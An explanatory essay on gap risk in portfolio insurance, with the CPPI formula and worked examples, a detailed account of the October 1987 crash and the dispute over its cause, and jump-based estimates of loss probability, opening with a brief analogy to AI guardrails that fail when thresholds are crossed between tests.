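# Gap risk in portfolio insurance and in AI safeguards

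## How a trading rule can guarantee a minimum value, and when it cannot

Portfolio insurance is a way of holding shares or other risky assets while keeping the portfolio's value above a stated minimum. Pension funds were its main users in the 1980s, and banks later built it into savings products for private investors. Under its trading rule, the manager sells some of the risky assets when prices fall and puts the proceeds into safe ones such as government debt. The further prices fall, the more the manager sells, so very little is left in risky assets when the portfolio nears its minimum. When prices rise, the manager buys risky assets again.

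The guarantee depends on the manager being able to sell as prices fall. Prices sometimes drop so far and so quickly that the portfolio falls below its minimum before the manager can trade. Practitioners call this gap risk. Many AI guardrails, meaning the rules, tests and monitors that limit what an AI system may do or whether a company may deploy it, have a similar weakness because they depend on someone noticing in time that a measurement is nearing a dangerous level. If a system's abilities or actions can pass that level between tests, or faster than anyone can respond to an alarm, the safety margin may not protect anyone.

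### Floor, cushion and multiplier

The simplest version of the rule dates from 1986 and 1987, when André Perold, Fischer Black and Robert Jones put it forward under the name constant proportion portfolio insurance, or CPPI. It needs three quantities. The floor is the minimum value that the product promises. The cushion is the portfolio's current value minus the floor. The multiplier, m, is a fixed number that the investor or the bank chooses at the start. The rule is then:

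amount in risky assets = m × cushion

Perold and Sharpe (1995), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, a reprint of an article from early 1988, take a portfolio of $100 with a floor of $75 and a multiplier of 2. The cushion, which is the portfolio's value minus the floor, is $25. The rule puts twice the cushion, $50, into shares and the rest into the safe asset. If shares fall by 10%, the portfolio is worth $95 and the cushion is $20, so the rule allows only $40 in shares. The manager, who still has $45 there, sells $5.

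In a product with a maturity date, the floor rises over time because a promise to pay £100 in ten years costs less than £100 today. *Recent developments in portfolio insurance*, a 2008 Bank of England article by Pain and Rand, gives an example with an interest rate of 3%. The promise costs £74.40 at the outset, which leaves a cushion of £25.60, and a multiplier of 3 puts £76.80 into the risky asset. The asset's price then rises by 30% over two periods. The rule now requires £141.40 of the asset in a portfolio worth £126.10, so the investor borrows the difference. *Carbon-Penalised Portfolio Insurance Strategies in a Stochastic Factor Model with Partial Information* (2025) still defines the floor as the present value of the guaranteed sum.

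This example, which ignores interest, shows how the rule works and how it fails. A portfolio is worth 100, with a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 4. The cushion is 20, so the manager holds 4 × 20 = 80 in shares. Shares then fall by 10% three times, and the manager trades after each fall.

| | Portfolio value | Cushion | Shares held after trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.00 | 20.00 | 80.00 |
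| After the first 10% fall | 92.00 | 12.00 | 48.00 |
| After the second | 87.20 | 7.20 | 28.80 |
| After the third | 84.32 | 4.32 | 17.28 |

Three falls of 10% amount to a fall of 27.1%, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.729. If the whole 27.1% comes in one step, the portfolio loses 27.1% of the 80 held in shares, which is 21.68, and ends at 78.32, below the floor. The shares fall by the same percentage in both cases, so the 6.00 difference between the two results comes entirely from the sales made between the falls.

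The general condition follows in two lines. Call the cushion C, so that the portfolio holds mC in shares, and let shares fall by a fraction x before anyone can trade. The loss is mCx, and the new cushion is

C − mCx = C(1 − mx)

This is negative exactly when x is larger than 1/m. With a multiplier of 4 the limit is a fall of 25%, and with a multiplier of 2 it is 50%. Any smaller fall shrinks the cushion but leaves some of it: each 10% fall in the example multiplied the cushion by 0.6, and nobody reaches zero by multiplying by 0.6. (When the safe asset pays interest the limit is very slightly tighter.)

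The size of the cushion does not appear in the condition, so a portfolio far above its floor is no safer from a breach than one just above it. A larger cushion also makes the shortfall after a breach larger, because the shortfall is C(mx − 1). In the example, this is 1.68. If good years had first raised the cushion from 20 to 60, the same fall would have left the portfolio 5.04 below its floor.

*Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (2009) points out that a multiplier of 1 leaves no gap risk, because the strategy then amounts to a bond that pays the guarantee plus some shares that the investor doesn't need to trade before maturity. However, in the example only 20 would then go into shares, instead of 80. Investors use multipliers above 1 to get more exposure to shares, but this creates gap risk.

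### Buying a put and imitating one

An investor can also pay someone else for protection. A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, so a put held alongside shares offsets any loss below that price. Rubinstein (1985), in *Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance*, defined true portfolio insurance as a portfolio plus an insurance policy. The chance of a loss is zero, and the result depends only on the portfolio's final value, not on the path it took. But American exchanges did not list suitable puts, and the listed options had effective maturities of two or three months at most.

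The substitute was the synthetic put, which imitates a put by continual trading. Rubinstein and Leland's *Replicating Options with Positions in Stock and Cash* (1981) had explained how this works. Over a small price move, an option gains or loses about as much as a certain quantity of stock combined with cash or borrowing, so a manager who keeps adjusting that quantity can reproduce the option. For an insured portfolio, this means holding less stock as the market falls. Abken's *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in late 1987, simulated an insured portfolio using actual prices. When the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 4.8% on 11 September 1986, the stock holding in the simulated portfolio of about 250 went from 48 to 27. In practice, most managers kept their shares and sold index futures, which are contracts that fix a price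 for the index at a later date. This had the same effect and was cheaper and quicker.

In theory, a bought put and a synthetic put pay out the same. The writer of a bought put has accepted a premium and agreed in advance to bear the loss, however suddenly it comes. A synthetic put has no such counterparty, and neither does CPPI, so in both the manager depends on finding buyers at each step down, at prices close to the last one.

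A bought put protects the saver only if its writer can pay. Pain and Rand note that banks which sell such guarantees commonly hedge them by trading the underlying asset, selling as it falls. In that case the saver is protected, and the gap risk passes to the bank.

### Why any multiplier can look safe

The 1/m condition concerns a single fall between two trades. If prices never jump and the manager trades at every instant, each fall between trades is tiny, and it is smaller than 1/m whatever m is. Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, drew out what this implies in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of option pricing, where prices move continuously. The cushion behaves like an investment with m times the risky asset's volatility and m times its extra return over the safe rate. It can shrink towards zero but never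 gets there. The expected final value is

guarantee + initial cushion × e^((r + m(μ − r))T)

where μ is the expected return on the risky asset, r the safe rate and T the number of years. As long as μ is above r, a higher multiplier always raises the expected value, and no multiplier ever breaks the floor. An investor could therefore increase the expected return without limit and with no risk to the guarantee. Cont and Tankov rightly call this paradoxical. The mathematics is correct, and the absurdity comes from the two assumptions of continuous prices and continuous trading.

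Even in the model, the rule guarantees only the floor, and an investor who follows it can end up with less than someone who held only the safe asset. The rule sells after falls and buys after rises, so it loses money whenever prices reverse. In the example above, a 10% fall in share prices followed by a full recovery leaves the portfolio at 97.33. Pain and Rand simulated 10,000 ten-year paths without jumps, with a multiplier of 4 and weekly trading. The portfolio returned less than the safe asset on 37 paths at a volatility of 10% a year, on 4,959 at 20%, and on 9,034 at 30%.

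In practice, choosing the multiplier m means guessing the largest fall that could happen before the next trade. In *On the optimal design of a new class of proportional portfolio insurance* (2024), a multiplier fitted to jumps of one known size leaves no gap risk, but the probability of a breach rises rapidly as the error in the estimated size grows.

### Jumps, reaction delays and feedback

A jump is a move with no chance to act between its start and its end. Shares can open in the morning well below last night's close, and a bond can lose much of its value the moment its issuer defaults. Cont and Tankov also mention thinly traded funds, where the next available price may be far from the last because so few people trade them. Trading faster does not help against a jump, because there is no intermediate price at which to sell. A smaller multiplier or a real put does help. Rubinstein (1988),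 in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, listed continuous prices and low trading costs as the two preconditions that the crash of October 1987 undermined.

The floor can also break when prices move smoothly, if the response is slow. Reaction delay is the time between a move and the completed protective response, and everything that happens to prices in that time counts as one fall. Balder, Brandl and Mahayni (2005), in *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading*, isolated this effect by letting prices move continuously while the manager trades only on fixed dates. Their portfolio runs for a year, promises back the whole initial investment and has a multiplier of 12, which is high, so a fall of about 8% between two dates is enough to break the floor. The probability of ending the year at or below the guarantee was:

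| Trading dates in the year | Volatility 10% | Volatility 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.15% | 54.3% |
| 24 | 0.02% | 32.0% |
| 48 | 0.00% | 5.8% |
| 96 | 0.00% | 0.1% |

These figures include no price jumps. With monthly trading and 20% volatility, the chance of a large enough fall is only about 6% in any one month, but over twelve months it is more than half. Doubling the volatility made a rule that nearly always works fail more often than not, and more frequent trading made it reliable again. However, Balder and colleagues found that adding a few trading dates can raise the probability of a shortfall before further dates lower it. Each date is another occasion on which the cushion may turn out to be gone. If it is, the portfolio holds only safe assets until maturity (a state known as cash-lock) and cannot profit from a recovery.

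Some trading delays come from the asset itself. Pain and Rand observe that most hedge funds let investors withdraw money only at fixed intervals, usually of a month or more, so a manager who insures a holding in such a fund cannot trade more often than that.

Feedback is a different kind of problem, because the rule's own trades enlarge the fall it protects against. The 1/m condition treats the size of the fall as given, which is reasonable for one small portfolio in a large market. But after a fall of x, the rule requires the manager to sell a fraction (m − 1)x of the original shareholding. In the example, the first 10% fall led to sales of 24 out of 80, or 30%. If portfolios like this one made up a tenth of the market, a 10% fall would trigger simultaneous sales worth 3% of the whole market. A higher multiplier therefore both reduces the largest fall the portfolio can survive and increases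 the selling that follows any fall. Perold and Sharpe expected markets to become more volatile as more investors adopted such rules, because there would be too few buyers when prices dropped.

How much this matters depends on how deep the market is. Pain and Rand's industry contacts thought the selling was modest relative to the markets concerned and not a significant factor in the turmoil of 2007. Pain and Rand also report that, as a precaution, many providers trade only once the portfolio has moved outside an agreed band. This reduces feedback by avoiding a stream of small sales, but it lengthens the reaction delay and can make the eventual sale larger.

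*An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility* (Grossman, 1987) gives an early account of how portfolio insurers' own selling can push prices down. It compares real puts with synthetic ones, which are trading rules that imitate a put. If everybody tried to buy puts against a 25% fall, the puts would become very expensive. Investors would see what their protection cost, and traders with spare money would see that it might be profitable to keep some ready for a slump. A trading rule has no such price. In Grossman's model, potential buyers must therefore decide how much money to hold back before they know how many people are using the rule. They choose an amount that suits the average case, which is too much when few use it and too little when many do. If many are using it when bad news arrives, they all sell together and the price drops straight to a level at which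 buyers can be found, so insurers cannot guarantee a floor that depends on selling above that level.

Grossman argued that users of the rule cannot know whether they can carry it out unless they know how many others are relying on it. He did not argue that portfolio insurance was bad or that it had already made markets more volatile. The paper came out in August 1987, two months before the crash.

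## The crash of October 1987

Most of the portfolio insurance programmes running in October 1987 were synthetic puts, whose managers traded mainly in index futures. CPPI was only about a year old, though accounts of the crash sometimes describe it as the rule that failed. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein marketed synthetic-put insurance through their firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein (LOR). Competitors soon followed, as Bookstaber recounts in *This Is the End* (2017), since the option mathematics was well known.

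The Brady Report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) is the fullest record of the crash. It estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60 to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of 1987. After a 10% fall in the market, a typical programme called for selling more than 20% of the portfolio. CPPI with a multiplier of 3 would require selling about the same share. Several of the large vendors were allowed to trade only futures, not their clients' shares.

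The Task Force also found that pension funds that adopted the strategy usually bought more shares as the market rose, because they expected to be able to sell quickly. These funds therefore had more to sell in October than they would have had without the insurance. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, cites a Wall Street Journal article of 12 October, two days before the fall began, in which critics warned that insurance selling "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

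### Wednesday to Friday: the backlog builds

Two pieces of news on Wednesday 14 October started the crash. That morning, the American government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and interest rates rose. Investors also learned of a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits from corporate takeovers, and shares in likely takeover targets dropped.

As the market fell, portfolio insurers sold futures, which pushed futures prices below the value of the underlying shares. Index arbitrageurs, who buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other, then bought futures in Chicago and sold shares in New York. Their trades spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. The figures below come from the Task Force.

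| Day | Change in the Dow Jones index | Insurers' sales of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 points | $0.53 billion |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 points | $0.97 billion |
| Friday 16 October | −108 points | $2.1 billion |
| Monday 19 October | −508 points | $4.0 billion |
| Tuesday 20 October | +102 points | $1.75 billion by 12:15 |

By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Applying the 20% rule to the lowest estimate of insured assets, the Task Force calculated that insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. According to Carlson, insurers ran their models only periodically and traded in batches, because recalculating took time and every trade cost money. This may partly explain the shortfall.

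The insurers carried their unsold remainder over to Monday. In a case the Task Force calls extreme, an adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares, even though the client had followed the adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday. Other traders knew roughly how the formulas worked and could see that the insurers were behind. Some sold on Thursday and Friday, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had caught up. A few mutual funds also had a backlog of sales, because on Friday their customers withdrew $750 million more than the funds raised by selling shares.

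### Monday: the link between futures and shares breaks

On the New York Stock Exchange, a dealer called a specialist ran the trading in each stock and was supposed to keep it orderly. On Monday morning, many specialists had so many more sell orders than buy orders that they did not start trading on time. At 10:00, half an hour into the session, 95 of the stocks in the S&P 500 had not started trading. Carlson, drawing on the report of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), estimates that they made up 30% of the index's value.

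The published index still used Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened, so it was too high. Futures had opened on time and much lower, so they looked cheap by comparison. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares at whatever price they could get. When the shares opened, they found that they had sold for less than they expected. From about 10:50 they hurried to buy futures to cover themselves, and the market rose for an hour.

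Insurers' sales then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 and 14:00 they sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares. The Dow fell by almost 9% in that time, and the futures by 14.5%. One institution had begun to sell shares directly at about 10:30, and by 14:00 it had sold thirteen batches of just under $100 million each. Shortly after 13:00, news spread that the SEC's chairman had mentioned a possible temporary halt in trading. Carlson reports that the news led to more sales because traders feared a closed market would trap them in their positions.

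At about 14:00 many of the arbitrageurs who had kept prices in the two markets close together stopped trading. An arbitrageur who buys futures has to sell the matching shares almost at once, and the exchange's automated order system had fallen too far behind to allow this. Arbitrageurs had been among the main buyers of futures, and without them futures fell to 20 points below the share index. People who might have bought shares saw the discount and held back. In the last hour and a quarter the Dow dropped by nearly 300 points. It ended the day down 508 points, or 22.6%, and S&P 500 futures ended down 29%.

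Over the day, insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, more than 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. Three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares. The Task Force estimated that the specialists together started the day with no more than $3 billion to spend.

Even so, insurers sold much less than their formulas required, which the Task Force estimated at $20 to $30 billion over these few days. Leland (2011), in *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a review for the British government, recalled that insurers had wanted to sell almost three times as much on Monday as they managed to. That would be close to $18 billion, which fits the Task Force's numbers well, since insurers began the day with at least $8 billion still to sell and the day's fall added more. Leland also recounts that LOR's trader warned that placing all the program's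 orders would send the futures market to zero, and that the firm advised the trader to hold back.

### Tuesday: the halt

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it would supply the financial system with cash. The Dow rose almost 200 points in the first hour, and the futures opened 10% higher. At 10:00 the insurers and other traders began to sell futures heavily again. By 12:15 the futures had fallen 27%, to a price that implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was just above 1,700.

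Normally a discount of that size would have attracted arbitrageurs at once. But the New York exchange had barred its member firms from using the automated system for arbitrage on their own account. Many other investors had no authority to buy futures, and some who had it were afraid to buy. The clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, still owed two investment banks about $1.5 billion, and the delay had started a false rumour that it could not pay.

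The options exchange in Chicago suspended trading at 11:45, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the S&P 500 futures traded, followed at 12:15. With futures closed, most insurers had no way to sell. The Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 13:00, insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. It recovered after several large companies announced share buybacks, and closed 102 points up.

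These two hours are the closest thing to an experiment that the crash offers, because the insurers' main market closed and reopened while little else seemed to change. It is a poor experiment, though, because the halt also hid the futures price, which had pointed to a further fall, and removed the cheap alternative to buying shares. Any of these three changes could have caused the rally, and the Task Force lists them all.

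### How the insured portfolios fared

Rubinstein found that most programmes did not fall below their minimum returns, though many did worse than their users had expected. He was a partner in the largest vendor and so had an interest in this result, but it is plausible. With a multiplier of 3, a CPPI portfolio falls below its floor only if prices drop by more than a third between trades. Monday's fall was smaller than that, even in the futures market, though this threshold is only a rough guide for synthetic puts, which have no fixed multiplier.

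Rubinstein also found that the size of a programme's hedge going into the crash probably mattered more than how much it traded during it. Programmes that were half hedged, for example, probably did better than more aggressive ones.

The disappointing results came partly from the price of the hedge. According to Leland, arbitrage had normally kept futures within about 0.1% of the value of the shares. On Monday they fell 10% below it. A fund that sells futures at 90 against shares worth 100 locks in a value of about 90, so it pays 10% for protection that used to cost almost nothing. The insurers' formulas did not account for this cost, at least at first. In interviews for the *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), institutional investors told staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, that many insurers had abandoned or reduced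 their planned sales, and that some had ended their programmes on Monday because they would not sell at such discounts. Their clients then had less protection than planned while prices were still falling.

The record of the crash shows reaction delay more clearly than any other way a floor can fail. Portfolio insurers were at least $8 billion behind on their selling before Monday began. On Monday the exchange reported some trades more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through.

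The evidence for a jump is more mixed. Some individual shares did jump. The Task Force cites two large companies that opened 17% and 19% down and regained most of the loss within an hour. The market as a whole fell more gradually. At 10:30, when most shares had opened, the Dow was only about 100 points below Friday's close. It lost the other 400 or so over the next five and a half hours, in the heaviest trading the exchange had ever seen. A small investor could have sold at many prices on the way down, although perhaps not at the price on the screen. But an insurer with a billion dollars to sell would have found buyers for only part of the order at each price, so the decline affected it much as a jump would have.

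The delay was partly a result of feedback. LOR's trader held orders back because placing them would have pushed prices down further, and the delay left LOR's clients exposed for longer. The dispute about the crash is mainly over how far insurers' completed sales pushed prices down.

### The dispute over the cause

The Task Force blamed what it called mechanical selling, which ignored price. It said that the news of 14 October led portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds to sell, that other traders sold because they expected more of these sales, and that the resulting price falls made the insurers sell again. The SEC took a milder version of this view. In a passage quoted in Shiller's *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (1988), it called strategies involving futures "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines", though not the sole cause. The SEC was also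 concerned about the effect on potential buyers, who could not know how much more selling was coming.

The CFTC's staff disagreed. With the SEC, they obtained the timed trades of sixteen firms, including twelve broker-dealers and three large portfolio insurers, to test what they called the "cascade theory". In this theory, insurers push futures down, arbitrageurs pass the fall on to shares, and the lower share prices make insurers sell again. The data did not fit the theory well. Arbitrageurs' sales of shares made up about 6% of New York volume on Monday, compared with 13% on the previous Wednesday, when the fall was far smaller. Arbitrage diminished sharply after 14:00 on Monday, before the worst of the decline. Insurers sold futures all day, but their heaviest selling did not coincide with the weakest prices. In the first half hour, a single mutual fund group sold nearly three times as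 many shares as the arbitrageurs.

The CFTC's staff added that a purely technical fall should reverse once the technical selling stops. A week later, with little arbitrage or insurance selling left, the Dow was only 55 points above Monday's close. The staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry accepted that portfolio insurance had contributed significantly to the selling in futures. Carlson reports that the inquiry regarded it as one source of selling among many, and too small to explain the crash.

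Both the Chicago exchange and the regulator of its futures had something to lose if futures were blamed. Their evidence still counts against the strict form of the cascade theory, which requires arbitrage to carry every round of selling from Chicago to New York. It is weaker against the Task Force's broader account, because insurers also sold shares directly, without arbitrage. And if other traders sell because they expect the insurers to, prices will fall before the insurers' orders arrive, so the half-hourly timing of those orders proves little.

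Other explanations are based on news. Peter Fortune (1993), in a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, worked out how far the rise in interest rates should have lowered share prices. When shares cost 20 times earnings, a standard valuation formula implies that prices fall by about 20 times any rise in the discount rate. Yields on long-term government bonds rose by 0.32 percentage points between Tuesday 13 October and Friday, which implies a 6.4% fall in share prices, compared with an actual fall of about 10%. So interest rates can explain much of the first week's decline, but there was no comparable news to explain Monday's crash.

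Fortune also discusses Richard Roll's comparison of 22 national stock markets. All of them fell in October 1987, and the American market fell less than most, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American business. This is probably the best argument against blaming the crash entirely on portfolio insurers. Its strength depends on whether the other markets fell independently, which the order of events leaves unclear. London was already down 10% at midday on Monday, before New York opened, though American mutual funds were among the sellers there. Tokyo lost only 2.5% on Monday and had its large fall after New York's. Fortune objects that Roll gave no reason why expectations should have collapsed everywhere at once. Fortune also points to evidence that American company executives, who should have been the first to know of bad news, bought unusually large amounts of their own firms' shares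 that month.

Shiller surveyed investors straight after the crash and doubted that portfolio insurance had made much difference. Only 5.5% of the surveyed institutions used it, while 10.2% of them, and about 10% of wealthy individuals, had some kind of stop-loss policy, a plan to sell if prices fell by a certain amount. People had cut their losses this way long before anyone wrote down a formula for it, and Shiller thought many of the portfolio insurers' clients might have sold anyway. He put more weight on investors' state of mind. In the few days before the crash, about a third of the individuals and half of the institutions had been thinking or talking about 1929. When prices dropped, many of them took it for the crash they had half expected.

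The survey counted institutions, not the money they managed, so it does not contradict the Task Force's figures for how much portfolio insurers sold. It strengthens the feedback argument in one respect, because if twice as many institutions had stop-loss plans as had portfolio insurance, any fall would have set off more selling than the insurers' alone. Shiller accepted that a cascade might have been one important factor.

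### Selling that looks like bad news

A common objection to the Task Force's account is that the insurers sold too little to matter. Over four days they sold about $13.75 billion, or 0.63% of the value of the shares listed in New York. If the shares were worth as much as before, it is hard to see why other investors needed a 20% or 30% discount to buy so few of them.

*Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) models a market in which some investors know more than others about what shares are worth, and the rest learn what they can from the price. If the price drops, uninformed investors suspect that somebody has had bad news and are reluctant to buy. The model also includes hedgers, who sell more as the price falls, whatever the news. When other investors don't know how much of this hedging there is, they mistake it for selling by people with information, lower their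 estimate of what the shares are worth, and buy less.

Investors normally want more shares when the price is lower. In the model in Krause's *Hedging and market crashes*, enough hedging creates a range of prices over which they want fewer shares as the price falls. This feedback means that no price within the range is stable, so when the market reaches the upper edge, slightly worse news makes the price jump to the lower edge.

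The effect of hedging on prices depends heavily on whether other investors know about it. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, a 1997 newspaper article, summarises the estimates. If insured assets make up 5% of the market, hedging can set off a 30% fall when other investors are completely unaware of it, but only a 1% fall when they are fully informed. In October 1987, insured assets made up roughly 2% to 3% of the market ($60 to $90 billion out of about $3.5 trillion).

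Grossman's model also depends on hidden demand for insurance, but its buyers have not kept enough money ready, whereas those in Gennotte and Leland's model may have the money but be afraid to use it. Leland believes this happened in 1987, when large pension funds with cash to spare stayed out because they thought the sellers might know something they didn't. That fear would also explain why prices did not recover within days, which the CFTC's staff had taken as evidence against the insurers. Leland's real example of selling that everyone understood is the Japanese government's sale, a year later, of over $24 billion of shares in the telephone company NTT. The sale was about four times what insurers had sold on 19 October, yet the price hardly moved. But the government had announced it beforehand and buyers had time to prepare, so the comparison makes the theory look better supported than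 it is.

The model's weak point is its assumption about who knew of the insurers' selling, which was not a complete secret in 1987. The Wall Street Journal had written about it, and on Thursday and Friday some traders could see that the insurers were behind on their selling and sold ahead of them. Publishing the insurers' plans would have reassured some buyers, but it would also have shown other traders when to sell ahead of the insurers.

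### Estimating the effect of the sales

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023), Kyle and Obizhaeva tried to measure how far sales of this size should move prices. The usual assumption is that selling 1% of all shares lowers the price by about 1% at most. On that assumption, the insurers' sales would have lowered the market by 0.63%. In 1988, Leland and Rubinstein themselves used similar reasoning to argue that the sales had been far too small to cause the crash.

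Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that this extrapolates wrongly from single shares to the whole market. In a busy market, large trades arrive more often, so a day there corresponds to many days in a quiet one. They estimate that a day in the whole American stock market is equivalent to about 225 days in a fairly ordinary share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in the market as a whole would therefore be like selling 5% of an ordinary share's daily volume every day for 225 days. Their formula for the fall in price, in its simplest form, is

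fall = constant × (daily turnover × volatility)^(1/3) × volatility × (amount sold ÷ daily turnover)

Selling a quarter of a day's turnover in a share with a turnover of $40 million a day and a daily volatility of 2% lowers its price by about 1.25%. The whole American market, in the example, has 6,750 times the turnover and half the volatility, so its turnover times volatility is 3,375 times as large. The price effect scales with the cube root of that number, which is 15, and with volatility, which halves it to 7.5. Selling a quarter of a day's turnover in the whole market should therefore lower prices by 7.5 × 1.25%, or about 9.4%.

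In 1987 the insurers' sales over four days equalled 67% of a normal day's combined turnover in shares and futures. For sales of that size, the formula gives a price fall of between 11.9% and 16.8%, depending on how many earlier months are used to measure normal turnover and volatility. From Wednesday morning to midday the following Tuesday, the Dow fell by about 32% and the futures by about 40%. On these estimates, the insurers' selling accounts for between a third and a half of the fall in the Dow. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the news of 14 October and the breakdown of arbitrage may have added to the fall.

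These numbers are much less certain than they look. The constant comes from about 400,000 orders in individual American shares between 2001 and 2005, and applying it to an entire market in 1987 is a large extrapolation. In tests on other episodes, the formula does well for January 2008, when Société Générale sold off a rogue trader's positions: it gives a fall of 10.8%, and prices fell by 9.4%. For the last week of October 1929 it gives 46%, but the actual fall was 25%. For a large order in the futures market on 22 October 1987 it gives 6%, but the actual fall was 22%. The formula seems accurate enough to distinguish a fall of 15% from one of 0.6%, but not from one of 30%. Kyle had also worked on the Task Force's staff, so this is not an entirely independent check on its conclusions.

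Portfolio insurers most likely made a substantial fall much worse, though nobody has shown convincingly how much worse. Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, argue that portfolio insurance is the only plausible explanation for the size and order of the events. That claim is too strong, because markets abroad also fell and there were many other sellers. The view that the insurers sold too little to matter has also become hard to defend, because it relies on an assumption about price impact that Kyle and Obizhaeva give good reasons to doubt.

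Rubinstein expected investors to buy options instead of following trading rules, and Leland's review describes a similar shift. Pension and mutual funds now mostly avoid running such rules themselves. Funds that promise protection typically buy a put from an investment bank, so the banks now do the selling in a falling market.

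## CPPI products, the price of a jump, and the crash of 2008

A bank that guarantees the floor of a CPPI product must cover any shortfall at maturity. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* treats this guarantee as a put option on the whole strategy, which the investor receives with the product. To price that option or cap the multiplier, the bank has to estimate how often prices will fall too far before the manager can rebalance. Cont and Tankov proposed a formula for this in February 2007, about a year and a half before the worst of the financial crisis.

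### How often a fall is too large

In their model, the manager can trade at every instant, but prices sometimes jump. Only a single downward jump of 1/m or more can break the floor, so the bank just needs to know how often such jumps occur.

Suppose they occur on average *a* times a year, independently of each other. The chance that none occurs in T years is e^(−aT), and so

probability of loss = 1 − e^(−aT)

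If a large enough jump comes once in a hundred years on average, a five-year product has a 4.9% chance of falling below its floor. The formula for this probability does not include the market's everyday ups and downs.

Such large jumps are too rare to count, so the rate has to come from a model of jump sizes. Cont and Tankov use one by Steven Kou, in which jumps become exponentially rarer as they get larger. The model measures jumps in the logarithm of the price, where a fall of 1/m has the size −ln(1 − 1/m). If the average downward jump has the size η, the fraction of downward jumps that are at least this large is

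e^(ln(1 − 1/m)/η) = (1 − 1/m)^(1/η)

Multiplying this by d, the number of downward jumps a year, gives the rate *a*, and therefore

probability of loss = 1 − exp(−T × d × (1 − 1/m)^(1/η))

From ten years of daily Microsoft share prices, ending in December 2006, Cont and Tankov estimated that the shares made 83.5 jumps a year and that 34% of these were downward. That makes d about 28.4. Their estimate of η is 0.0262, so the average downward jump was about 2.6%. With a multiplier of 3, only about one downward jump in five million is large enough to break the floor. These are the results for several multipliers:

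| Multiplier | Fall that breaks the floor | Average wait for such a fall | Probability of a loss within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 185,000 years | 0.003% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 2,070 years | 0.24% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 176 years | 2.8% |
| 5.5 | 18.2% | 75 years | 6.5% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 13 years | 33% |

Cont and Tankov themselves give a 5% probability of loss for a multiplier of about 5.5, apparently read off their chart. The difference is small compared with the effect of raising the multiplier from 3 to 5.5, which makes a loss more than two thousand times as likely.

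The size of the loss depends partly on the shares' expected return. General Motors and Microsoft shares had nearly the same loss probabilities, but Microsoft's expected return was about 30% a year and General Motors' was almost zero. A CPPI fund that held Microsoft would therefore have built up a large cushion, and bought shares worth several times that cushion, before the jump came. Over three years with a multiplier of 5, its average loss, when it made one, was almost as large as the original investment. The model sets no limit on borrowing, but Pain and Rand report that real products often did.

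### What ten years of prices can establish

Ten years of prices are too few to establish a wait of 185,000 years. By Cont and Tankov's estimates, a ten-year sample should contain about five downward jumps of 10% or more, and has only a 5.5% chance of containing one of 20% or more. The sample therefore provides very little direct evidence about the falls that break a floor. The first three rows of the table assume that large jumps become rarer with size at the same rate as small ones.

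Small errors in that rate have large effects. If the average downward jump were 3.0% instead of 2.6%, the five-year probability of a loss at a multiplier of 5.5 would rise from 6.5% to 16%.

The obvious test is a day like 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell by 22.6%, but the data begin nine years later. If the price falls by 20% before the manager can trade, a portfolio with a multiplier of 3 loses 60% of its cushion and stays above its floor. With a multiplier of 5.5, it loses 110% of its cushion and ends up below the floor by 10% of the cushion's value before the fall.

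The 1987 crash does not refute the Microsoft figures, because one such day in a century is consistent with an average wait of 176 years. But most CPPI products held indices or funds, which are usually steadier than a single share, and a model fitted to a steadier asset in calm years gives even lower probabilities. Khuman and Constantinou, in *How does CPPI perform against the simplest guarantee strategies?*, fitted their model to eight years of the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Its largest one-day fall in that time was 5.6%. In their simulations of a five-year product with a multiplier of 4 and daily trading, the portfolio ended below the guarantee in 0.013% of cases. When they doubled the expected return and the volatility, this rose to 0.26%.

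Cont and Tankov saw this problem. They wrote that their data showed a fairly low level of jump risk, and that a risk manager should not necessarily use those data but could instead choose the jump parameters as a stress test. That is sensible advice, but it means that the multiplier from the formula depends on someone's judgement of how bad a fall to prepare for.

### Slow trading without jumps

Balder and colleagues, whose model has fixed trading dates and no jumps, had approached gap risk from the other side. If there are n trading dates and q is the chance of a fall that breaks the floor between one date and the next, then

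probability of loss = 1 − (1 − q)^n

This formula is nearly the same as the previous one, but q responds differently to faster trading in the two models. When prices move continuously and the intervals are already short, halving the interval cuts the chance of a large fall by much more than half. The total risk therefore shrinks, even with twice as many intervals, and it goes to zero as trading speeds up. A jump is half as likely in half the time, so doubling the number of intervals leaves the total risk unchanged.

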